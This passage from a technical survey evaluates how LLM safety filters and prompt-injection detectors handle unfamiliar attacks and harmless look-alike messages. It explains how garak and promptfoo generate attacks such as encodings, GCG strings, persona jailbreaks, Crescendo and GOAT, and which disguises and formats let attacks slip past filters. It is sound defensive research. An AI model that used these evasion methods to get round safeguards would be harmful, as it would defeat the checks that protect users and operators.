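Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much larger drop. He tested ten publicly available filters, most of them from large companies and built mainly to catch requests for harmful content. He used 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business. Others appeal to sympathy or directly demand that the model drop its rules.

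Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy of the ten filters. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine filters for which Young lists both figures did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

However, the two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain. About 500 of the public prompts (38%) are harmless, while only 10 of the new ones are. A filter that passes nearly everything will be right about nearly all the harmless prompts, which raises its accuracy on the public set but hardly changes it on the new set. Its accuracy would therefore be much lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

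Young's figures are detailed enough to separate the attacks from the harmless prompts. His breakdown of errors gives 800 public attacks and 135 new ones. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935, which is 767 attacks. It was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts. Depending on how many of the 10 harmless ones are among those 49, it caught between 39 and 49 of the new attacks, or 29–36%. That leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public attacks, or 90–91%. The same arithmetic for other filters gives these approximate results:

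| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
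| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains, at somewhere between 53 and 62 points. The drops for WildGuard and the larger Granite filter also remain substantial. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the attacks in each set and its higher score on the public prompts came from the harmless ones. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's drop also disappears.

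Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first on that measure. But it caught only about half the attacks in each set and handled 66% of harmless prompts correctly. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes including the harmful content it was supposed to stop. A filter that guessed at random would have no generalisation gap, so the gap is only informative alongside the catch rate and the false-positive rate.

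The larger difficulty is that the new attacks may be harder to catch. Young wrote them for the study, and he acknowledges that this could have favoured styles he expected to succeed. No filter caught more than a quarter of the 28 requests with a business framing. Some prompts that he labelled as attacks also look harmless, and a filter may well be right to let them through. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another comes from a customer who wants a refund after missing a return deadline because of a death in the family.

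The doubtful labels probably don't explain the whole drop. Most of them are in three groups, with 67 prompts in total. Even if all 67 were harmless and Qwen3Guard had passed every one, it would have caught only 39 to 49 of the remaining 68 attacks (57–72%), compared with 90% of the public attacks.

Three of the six filters in the table caught roughly the same share of the new attacks as of the public ones. If the new attacks were harder for any filter, we would expect all six to catch fewer of them. This suggests that the drop comes from something particular to the filters that did well on public prompts, such as having trained on those prompts or similar ones. The evidence is weak, because the three filters whose results barely changed weren't good at catching public attacks to begin with. Young suggests that the public prompts may have leaked into the filters' training data, but says he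 can't prove it.

### The same request in a different form

To avoid comparing different requests, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, took 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts from a public dataset and rewrote each with three published attack methods, one that encodes the text, one that hides it in program code, and one that breaks it up inside a template of instructions. They then ran LlamaGuard-8B on all 400 prompts.

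The filter caught 72 of the 100 plain requests, 50 in the template, 20 in program code and 12 in encoded form. The underlying request is the same in every version, so the change in form must have caused the drop. With 100 prompts in each group, each figure could be off by about ten points, but chance can't explain a drop from 72 to 12.

Yang and colleagues say the filter hadn't seen any of the three methods in training, which consisted largely of natural language. They tried only one method of each type, so another encoding or template might have given a different result. The experiment also doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because encoded text might be harder to classify even for a filter trained on plenty of it.

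### Filters that did transfer

Some filters have done well on attacks they were not trained on. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues tested AdvGuard, a system meant to stop people from extracting an application's system prompt. They used four published attack methods, all of which send the application many queries. In each round, they trained AdvGuard's classifier on three of the methods and tested it on the fourth. It caught 99.9% to 100% of the cases from the left-out method, with a mean of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms.

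Unlike most input filters, AdvGuard keeps a record of the session. It compares each new query with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. Unrelated questions mostly stay unlinked. A program trying to extract a prompt keeps sending variations on the same request, so its queries form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually strong links, and a small neural network flags those that look like attacks. The network receives only the strengths of the links and how they connect, not the words of any query.

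This probably explains the near-perfect transfer. The four methods write their queries differently, but all of them produce clusters of similar queries. AdvGuard also has a component that reads each message separately. That component alone caught 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, and adding the analysis of clusters raised this to 100%.

Nayan and colleagues left out a whole attack method each time, but the harmless test queries came from the same collections as the harmless training queries, which made that side of the test easier. In a separate test on attacks mixed into varied real conversations, the false-positive rate was 3.4%. The cluster analysis starts only once a cluster contains 30 queries, so an attacker who succeeds sooner has to get past only the component that checks single messages. The system is not meant to handle an attacker who uses several accounts.

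A more conventional filter did well on attacks from an unfamiliar source. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the company Mozilla.ai tested ten open-source prompt-injection filters on instructions planted in emails and tables from BIPIA, one of the datasets in Fomin's collection. PIGuard, a small trained classifier, caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai considered the task outside what any of the ten had been built for, but it doesn't report whether any of them had been trained on BIPIA.

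The other results varied widely. Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 than PIGuard on emails (0.87 against 0.86) and caught 82% of the attacks in them, but it caught only 2% of the attacks in tables. ProtectAI v2 caught 58% in emails and 4% in tables. Both sets of attacks come from the same benchmark, so the change in document type probably explains much of the drop. The Deepset filter and two others caught every attack but also raised many false alarms, which is consistent with Fomin's results for Deepset.

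The published catch rates and precision imply that PIGuard also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, compared with over half for Deepset and 6–7% for Sentinel. Those harmless prompts came from a different collection, WildGuardMix, and were not emails or tables with the attacks removed. A filter could therefore score well on this test by flagging anything that looks like a table. Only a test on ordinary emails and tables would show whether PIGuard does this.

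### What makes transfer easy or hard

AdvGuard's near-perfect result and LlamaGuard's 12% on encoded text are at opposite extremes, most likely because the filters rely on different things. Encoding a request removes every word a filter might recognise, and the attacker loses nothing as long as the model can decode the text. A program that extracts a system prompt by trial and error can't as easily stop sending similar queries, because that is how it makes progress. A filter should transfer better if it relies on something the attack can't do without. This is harder for a filter that sees one message at a time, since most of what it sees is wording and format, which an attacker can change.

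Mozilla.ai's results for Sentinel and Fomin's catch rates suggest that whether a filter catches an attack depends on the context in which it appears as well as the attack itself. Fomin's catch rates varied more within a category than between categories. His probe caught 91% of one set of plain harmful requests and 43% of another. A label such as "indirect injection" describes the attacker's goal, but a filter also has to handle differences in the kind of document, its layout and the style of whoever compiled the examples.

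A filter can also treat unfamiliar input as a warning sign. AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built in response to their experiment, measures how far its internal representation of a text is from those of the safe and unsafe examples in its training data. It flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks as unusual, and it updates itself on the texts it flags. However, its training had included other jailbreaks as examples of unusual input, and a harmless message in an unexpected format can also be unusual.

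The choice of harmless texts affects how well a filter appears to transfer to new attacks. Fomin held harmless datasets as well as attacks out of training, and his probe then flagged 17% of the Enron emails. Nayan and colleagues drew their harmless queries from familiar collections. A test that changes only the attacks can miss false positives, because a filter may keep catching attacks from new sources by flagging new material of all kinds.

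Varied training data should help, but Fomin's results show that it isn't enough by itself. Each of his probes was trained on 16 datasets and tested on a seventeenth, and on some of these held-out datasets the probes still lost 20 points or more. A small team that writes its own attacks has only one source, so a filter it repairs by hand against those attacks could show a larger gap than Fomin's probes did. None of these experiments tested such a filter. The closest case is Munirathinam's detector, whose perfect F1 did not carry over to outside documents.

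## Can a stricter setting catch the missed attacks without blocking harmless messages?

A team whose filter misses outsiders' attacks can lower the threshold and accept more false positives. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the scores the filter gives the missed attacks.

### What a lower threshold buys

Suppose an application receives 20,000 harmless messages and 20 attacks a day (all the figures in this example are invented). At a threshold of 0.5, its filter catches 14 of the attacks and blocks 1% of the harmless messages. At 0.2, it blocks 4% of the harmless messages.

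| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked per day | Attacks caught, if the six misses score 0.2–0.5 | Attacks caught, if the six misses score below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 20 | 14 |

The new threshold blocks 600 more harmless messages a day. It catches all six missed attacks if they score just below the old threshold, which works out to 100 extra blocked messages per attack caught. If the attacks score near zero, it catches none of them.

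Attacks are so rare that even at the higher threshold, 200 of the 214 blocked messages are harmless. Shire and Kim calculate that if one message in 1,000 were an attack, the filter with their best F1 would have a precision of only 7%.

### How low do missed attacks score?

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how many attacks ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 miss when they are set to block few harmless messages. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, far stricter than the usual 0.5, but the filters still missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the deepset collection itself.

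The hardest test used 150 instructions from BIPIA, planted in emails and tables. They tell the model to change the form of its reply, for instance by translating or encoding it, and contain nothing harmful in themselves. Biswas compared them with 778 harmless documents from the same source.

| Filter | Threshold | Attacks missed | Average score of missed attacks | Harmless documents flagged | AUC | Attacks missed after resetting the threshold |
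|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 69% | 0.007 | 40% | 0.42 | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.004 | 69% | 0.002 | 15% | 0.63 | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.021 | 97% | 0.004 | 3% | 0.59 | 100% |

For the last column, Biswas reset each threshold to flag 1% of these harmless documents. ProtectAI v2 then missed almost every attack. No threshold can fix this, because many harmless documents scored as high as the attacks or higher. Even at the original threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks, which is worse than picking documents at random.

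The threshold did make a difference on a second set of 60 planted instructions, which insert scams or misinformation. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of them while flagging 15% of the harmless documents. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it caught 32% of the planted instructions. A team could reasonably choose either setting, depending on how much trouble a blocked document causes.

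Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the attacks a filter misses, where p is the score the filter gives an attack. A value near 1 means that the missed attacks scored near zero. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack. But as Biswas acknowledges, a missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity can't be lower than one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, it is always at least 0.996. The average scores in the table are more informative because they show that the missed attacks scored well below thresholds that were already tiny.

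Biswas also criticises the usual check on whether scores can be trusted. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the texts that score 0.1 are attacks. The standard calibration error groups texts by score and averages the difference between each group's mean score and its actual share of attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low error of 0.062 on the scams and misinformation, but a filter that gave every text a score of zero would have had an error almost as low, about 0.072, because attacks made up just 7% of that test.

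Biswas therefore calculates the error on attacks alone, where the ideal score is always 1, and gets 0.907. This shows how low the attacks scored, but it doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense. A filter that gave every text in that test a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an attack-only error of 0.93.

A lower threshold might help more when a language model is the judge. When Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B this way, it missed 81% of the instructions that change the form of the reply, but it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its scores separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91, so the threshold was too high. How much a team would gain from lowering it is uncertain. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) prompted the same model differently and tested it on a broader set of BIPIA attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless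 inputs, the model caught only 15% of the attacks.

### Harmless messages that score like attacks

A stricter setting can avoid blocking harmless messages only if those messages score well below the threshold. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench largely to test this. Besides the ordinary test set, it has five "stress sets", which they froze before publication by recording a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect later changes.

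One stress set contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about security or about how to write a system prompt. Of these, 872 were selected by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and Shire and Kim wrote the other 600. Two people independently checked the labels of 200 prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were harmless.

Of the seven filters tested, the first three in the table were trained on the benchmark's own training texts and the other four were used as released, so F1 scores aren't comparable between the two groups.

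| Filter | F1, ordinary test | Outside harmless prompts flagged | Authors' harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word count | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT (small neural network) | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa (larger neural network) | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
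| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa filter has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of harmless texts in the ordinary test, but it flags almost a third of the security-related prompts from outside sources. A team could not tell this from the filter's F1 score.

The other stress sets test changes in the attacks or the format. DistilBERT caught 99% of attacks with disguised characters, but its training data had included the same kinds of disguise. It caught only 44% of attacks phrased as programming requests. Changes of format mostly caused false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped some of the tricky harmless prompts in a data format, padded them with other text or added an official-looking prefix, the DeBERTa filter flagged 81% of the altered prompts. The fifth set has similar numbers of each type of attack, and both neural networks caught at least 95% of every type.

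To test whether a better threshold would solve the problem, Shire and Kim trained each of their three filters five times from different random starting points (seeds) and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold, for any filter or seed, gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the outside harmless prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for the word-count filter, and the lowest in any single run was 12%.

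In one training run of the DeBERTa filter, 63% of the tricky harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5% scored in between, so moving the threshold across that range changes very little. The threshold with the best validation F1 was 0.01 for one seed and 0.904 for another, but the resulting filters performed much the same.

Shire and Kim chose the two limits, and their sweep covers only the filters they trained. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the outside prompts at its default setting, but it missed 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test. A team willing to miss more attacks can have fewer false alarms, but none of these filters kept both low.

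### Trigger words

Harmless prompts can score like attacks because they use the same words. In Shire and Kim's word-count filter, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" were among the words that counted most towards classifying a prompt as an attack. Their hand-written patterns did even worse, catching only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagging 23% of the tricky harmless prompts.

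Li and Liu (2024) call this trigger-word bias in *InjecGuard*. A typical case is a programmer asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu built a test for the bias called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, and a language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

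The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences, the Deepset filter 95% and ProtectAI v2 43%. Deepset also flagged most of the harmless texts in Fomin's study. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the NotInject sentences, but caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests. Some recent filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while a Granite filter flagged 1.8% and 10.6% respectively.

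### Training on harmless examples

To fix this, Li and Liu retrained their own filter on harmless sentences containing its trigger words. They found those words by running every token in the filter's vocabulary through it one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so they treated any token it flagged as a trigger word. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and trained the filter again from scratch. They called the new filter InjecGuard, then renamed it PIGuard in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

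The filter let through 87% of NotInject sentences, up from 64%, and caught slightly more attacks than before. But GPT-4o-mini had written the test sentences and the new training sentences from the same prompt template, which gave the remedy an advantage on this test. On tricky harmless texts from another benchmark, PINT, the share let through rose only from 88% to 91%. The filter had made fewer errors there to begin with, but they also fell by a smaller proportion, about a quarter compared with almost two-thirds on NotInject.

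Like the threshold, the remedy involves a trade-off between catching attacks and letting harmless messages through. With 500 of the new sentences, the filter caught 81% of attacks and let through 75% of the harmless messages in NotInject. With 2,000, it caught 71% and let through 93%.

Shire and Kim tested whether training on harmless examples like their own also reduces false positives on other people's harmless messages. They added 419 tricky harmless examples, in the style of their own prompts, to the training data and retrained both neural networks. The DeBERTa filter's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written, but barely changed on the outside prompts, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate on the outside prompts fell from 46% to 39%, but results varied enough between seeds that this could be chance. Varying the number of added examples between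 100 and 419 made no consistent difference.

This is the same overfitting as in a home-made attack suite, but with harmless prompts. If Shire and Kim had checked the retrained filter only against harmless prompts they had written, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. They did not try training on harmless examples from outside sources, which might work better. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that a filter trained on examples generated for particular contexts had fewer misses and false positives on their own data and also generalised to outside benchmarks.

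### False alarms in ordinary use

The stress-set figures don't show how many harmless messages a filter would block in ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim chose prompts likely to cause false alarms. Even among their outside prompts, the DeBERTa filter's false-alarm rate ranged from 5% to 37% depending on the source. In a hypothetical application where 2% of harmless messages resembled these prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test, the filter would block about 1.8% of harmless messages. A help desk for security software would have a far higher share blocked.

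For an application that uses tools, ordinary traffic also includes whatever the tools return. Liu collected harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent working with email, banking and travel tools. To get them, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls with no attack present. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs, compared with 9.4% of ordinary web pages, emails and software documentation. It gave a score of 1.00 to an output that only confirmed a password change. Since a single false alarm can stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of the tasks.

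With its threshold raised to flag 1% of harmless tool outputs, PIGuard caught 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, but Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's published training data. This overlap also makes PIGuard's high catch rates in Mozilla.ai's test weaker evidence that it can catch unfamiliar attacks, because that test used BIPIA too.

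Other filters in Liu's study raised few false alarms while catching a useful share of attacks. One from Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu searched the agent-related part of the filter's training data and found none of either benchmark's attacks, but found many instructions planted in documents and tool responses. On BIPIA's emails, tables and code, the filter caught 38% of the attacks.

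## How do garak and promptfoo come up with their attacks?

garak mostly sends attacks that other people have published, while promptfoo mostly has a language model write new ones for the application under test. The difference is one of emphasis, since garak can now compose attacks and promptfoo can draw on published collections. Both are automated red-teaming tools, which send many attacks to a system, collect its replies and judge which attacks succeeded. Their developers built them to test models and whole applications, so a team that wants to test only its input filter has to change the usual set-up.

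### A garak run from start to finish

garak (short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is free, open-source software that the chip company NVIDIA maintains together with outside contributors. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending data packets and analysing what comes back. garak does the same with prompts and replies.

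A run starts with what garak calls a generator, the system that is under attack and generates the replies. The generator can be a model on the user's computer, a commercial model, a web service, or any Python function that takes text and returns text. It doesn't have to contain a language model, so it can also be a filter.

Garak loads a probe, which is code that stores or generates one kind of attack. One probe uses PromptInject, a set of direct prompt injections that Perez and Ribeiro published in 2022. Each attack is an instruction to abandon the task and print a particular phrase. A run can send thousands of prompts. By default, garak requests ten replies to each prompt, according to its README for version 0.15.0. Repetition helps because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

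The user can add a buff, which rewrites each of a probe's prompts into one or more alternatives before garak sends them. Some buffs change the prompt to lower case or encode it. Another paraphrases it with a small language model that can run on an ordinary processor, and another translates it with DeepL into languages with little training data.

garak then passes each reply to a grader, which decides whether the attack succeeded. garak's developers call this component a detector, but it reads the model's reply, whereas the detectors in papers on input filters read the incoming message. For PromptInject, the grader only has to search for the phrase. Some graders are trained classifiers, such as one for toxic language, and one looks up the software packages that a model recommends to see whether they exist. Each probe names the graders that suit it, and a component called the harness sends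 the replies to them.

At the end of a run, garak produces a log of every prompt with its replies and grades, a "hit log" of the attacks that worked, and a summary to read in a browser. When Derczynski and colleagues ran garak on a version of GPT-3.5, the hit log had 11,426 entries. Some were ordinary-looking questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as whether a certain number is prime, rather than attacks that a filter should block.

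### Who wrote garak's probes?

People outside the garak team devised most of garak's attacks. Derczynski and colleagues give a source for each probe. One contains 666 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from online communities. Many of these prompts ask the model to adopt a persona without rules. The encoding probes, which hide an instruction in about fifteen encodings, follow work by the security researcher Kai Greshake. A probe that tries to make a model leak a conversation to an outside server is based on a method published by a researcher who goes by wunderwuzzi. Another, which uses characters invisible to people, follows a demonstration by Riley Goodside. The garak team wrote some probes itself, including a set of requests for malicious code.

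The people who wrote these attacks worked separately and had different goals. Some were studying models, others were looking for security holes, and those in the online communities mostly wanted answers that a model wouldn't give them. A team of two or three developers is unlikely to cover the same range. Derczynski and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare garak to a formal red team, which is meant to bring in a view from outside the "home team".

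Garak also includes attacks that researchers had published only as experimental code. Such code often needs a lot of work before it will run on another system, so a developer who reads about a new attack may never test it. With garak, the developer only has to choose the probe.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that garak composes

Most of garak's probes send fixed attacks, written or generated in advance, that don't change with the system's replies. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that working through a set list makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what an attacker could type. They also describe "dataset rot", in which scores on a published set of prompts rise as developers fix the problems it reveals, while a shrinking share of the set remains relevant to current risks. The same thing happens when a team tunes a filter on its own suite, but with a published set the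 whole industry does the tuning.

An attack found by automated search can still be a fixed string. GCG, a method by Zou and colleagues, searches for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. At each step, it chooses which characters to replace using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. garak can run this search or send strings that an earlier search produced. If it sends the earlier strings, the filter receives the same ones on every run.

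In a feedback-driven attack, a program revises the attack based on the system's replies. The first garak probe that Derczynski and colleagues built for this, atkgen, tries to provoke toxic language. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the human side of conversations in which people had gotten toxic replies from a model. The trained model then converses with the target, and each side sends five messages. It got toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open model.

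atkgen remembers nothing except the target's latest reply, and version 0.15.0 still labels it a prototype. Its training conversations have also been public for years, and developers have used them to make models less toxic. To keep the attacks fresh, Derczynski and colleagues designed it so that users can retrain it on the successful attacks in their own logs.

garak now has a more capable probe called GOAT, based on a method of the same name (Generative Offensive Agent Tester). The user supplies goals, or the probe picks five at random from a public list of harmful requests. For each goal, an attacker model writes an opening message and sends it to the target. It then writes down what it observes in the reply, what this implies for the goal, and which approach to try next, before composing a new message. Possible approaches include giving the target a persona, presenting the request as fiction,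 and surrounding it with harmless topics. The attacker keeps its notes from earlier turns, so it can build on an approach that partly worked.

By default, a GOAT conversation has at most five turns. A judge model inside the probe ends it early if the attack appears to have succeeded, and a separate grader then gives the official verdict. garak's developers recommend using different models for the attacker, target and grader, because using one model for several roles can lead to successful attacks being missed. GOAT is off in garak's default settings.

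garak's Agent Breaker probe is for applications in which a model uses tools. It reads a description of the agent's purpose and tools, or asks the agent what tools it has if the description is missing. An attacker model looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes attacks aimed at them, and checks in conversation with the agent whether they worked. This brings garak closer to promptfoo, because the attacks now depend on what the application does.

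### How garak scores a run

The basic score for each probe is the share of replies that the grader marks as safe. A result of 840/840 means all 840 replies passed, which would be 84 prompts at ten replies each. garak can also print the attack success rate with a 95% confidence interval.

garak also compares the target with other systems that its developers have tested recently. The comparison takes the form of a Z-score:

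Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation

If the target passes 60% of the time on a probe where other targets average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its Z-score is +2. garak rates anything above +1 as much better than average, even though 40% of attacks still succeed here. garak's documentation warns that a target can have a good Z-score and a poor absolute score.

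garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how the tool reduces all this to one number. It converts the pass rate and the Z-score for each pair of probe and grader into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and keeps the lower of the two. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes, and a weighted mean of the two results. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to bad grades. For three probes graded 5 and one graded 1, it is 2.5, while the ordinary average is 4.

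Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user chooses different probes and a failure may matter in one application but not in another. The Z-scores and grades garak added later make comparison easier, but the objection still applies. They mean little for a filter tested alone, since garak's comparison group isn't a set of input filters.

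### What has changed in garak since 2024

The July 2025 release notes for version 0.12.0 of garak (2025) list new probes that deliver attacks as audio. By version 0.15.0, the tool also had a probe that disguises text with invisible characters, look-alike letters, deletions and reordering, and one that appeals to the memory of the user's grandmother. Neither probe was in the 2024 paper, nor were GOAT and Agent Breaker.

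The 2024 probes were all in English. According to garak's *Translation Support*, garak can now translate prompts through outside services, so the same probes can test a filter in other languages. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, an outside review, lists version 0.15.0 in May 2026, 0.16.0 in August and 0.17.0 in September. A team comparing this month's result with last year's therefore needs a record of which version and probes it used each time, because a lower score may come from harder attacks.

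### A promptfoo run from start to finish

promptfoo began as an open-source tool for checking how well prompts and models perform. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), the company behind it dates from 2024 and later added a commercial platform. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) adds that the two sides did not disclose the terms. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and says it will continue the open-source project with Promptfoo's team.

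A run involves up to three models. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes them as the target, an adversarial model that writes the attacks, and a grader that reads the target's replies.

A promptfoo user first describes the application's purpose. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives an example description for a healthcare assistant. It lists what patients can do, such as see their own records and book appointments, and what the assistant must not access, such as other patients' records. It also includes sample patient numbers and doctors' names. If the user writes no description, promptfoo tries to infer the purpose from the application's prompts. The user can also describe several situations, such as use by an ordinary patient and use by an administrator, and promptfoo then generates separate tests for each.

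Plugins turn this description into test inputs. Each plugin covers one type of failure, such as revealing personal data, making a contract without permission, or following instructions hidden in a document. It writes five tests unless the user asks for more. For the healthcare assistant, a plugin for unauthorised access might write a message from a patient who asks for someone else's test results and gives a plausible reason. Users can also state their own rule in plain words, such as a limit on refunds, and promptfoo will write attacks that try to make the application break it.

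Some plugins take their tests from published collections instead. These collections include HarmBench and CyberSecEval, which researchers use to compare models, and a set of jailbreaks by Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker.

Strategies then alter the test inputs or control their delivery. One strategy might encode every input, while another uses an input to start a long conversation. Applying three encodings to 50 test inputs and keeping the originals gives 200 tests. Those tests contain only 50 ideas, so 200 is a poor measure of how much evidence the run provides.

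promptfoo sends the results to the target, which can be a model, a web service, a page in a browser or a script that the user writes. A grader model reads each reply and decides whether the application stayed within its intended behaviour. As Promptfoo's *About the Grader* explains, it bases this decision on the user's description of the application. Users can correct it with written instructions or with examples of replies that should pass or fail.

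By default, GPT-5 both writes the attacks and grades the replies. If the application also runs on GPT-5, one model fills all three roles, which garak's developers advise against.

### Fixed and feedback-driven strategies in promptfoo

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* separates strategies that apply a fixed transformation from those that use an attacker model. The fixed transformations include encoding the text, replacing letters with similar-looking ones, converting the text to speech or images, and inserting it into well-known jailbreak templates. They take little compute because no model has to write the attack. Promptfoo warns that they are easy to detect and that model developers have often trained their models to resist them.

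A test input can be new and still count as a fixed attack. If a plugin writes a message for the healthcare assistant and an encoding strategy converts it, the message is new, but it won't change if the filter blocks it.

In the basic feedback-driven strategy, an attacker model rewrites the input, promptfoo sends the new version to the target, and a judge assesses the reply. The attacker uses this assessment in its next attempt, and the process repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. A more elaborate version sorts attacks into types and records which have worked on this target. Other strategies spread an attack over a conversation. Crescendo, for example, begins with innocent messages and moves gradually towards the real request, going back a step when the target refuses.

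The attacker's memory can also include facts about the application. Promptfoo (2025) describes an attack agent that obtained a patient's number in one part of a test and reused it to look up that patient in the prescription system. A fixed attack couldn't do this because its author wouldn't know the number.

Promptfoo estimates that most encodings raise attack success rates by 20–30%, the basic feedback-driven strategy by 60–80%, and most conversational strategies by 70–90%. These are the vendor's own figures for attacks on applications, and they don't show how often each strategy would get past a particular filter. They do suggest that attacks become less effective over time, since Promptfoo gives GCG an increase of only 0–10%, whereas Derczynski and colleagues described GCG in 2024 as powerful and likely to work across models.

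One strategy supplies regression tests rather than new, held-out attacks. It adds tests that the application failed on earlier runs, to check that repairs still work.

### What happens on promptfoo's servers

promptfoo runs on the user's machine and can attack any system that the machine can reach, including one inside a company network. The attacks themselves may come from elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a program on the user's machine that requests attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, sends them to the target, and passes on information about earlier attempts when it needs a follow-up.

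Promptfoo's configuration guide gives two accounts of which service writes the attacks by default. One passage says that promptfoo writes and grades attacks through the user's own OpenAI account if there is one, and through Promptfoo's servers otherwise. Another says that Promptfoo's remote service writes them. The guide also says that users who are logged in to Promptfoo's cloud product get remote generation unless they turn it off. A team with a confidential application should check which service its own installation uses, because tailoring attacks to an application requires information about what it does, and revising them requires some information about how it replied.

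Promptfoo lets users turn off remote generation and use their own model, but warns that this usually produces worse attacks because attack quality depends heavily on the model. Two teams that run the same plugins and strategies may therefore face attacks of quite different strength. garak's fixed probes avoid this problem because everyone with the same version gets the same prompts.

### Four ways to get attacks the team did not think of

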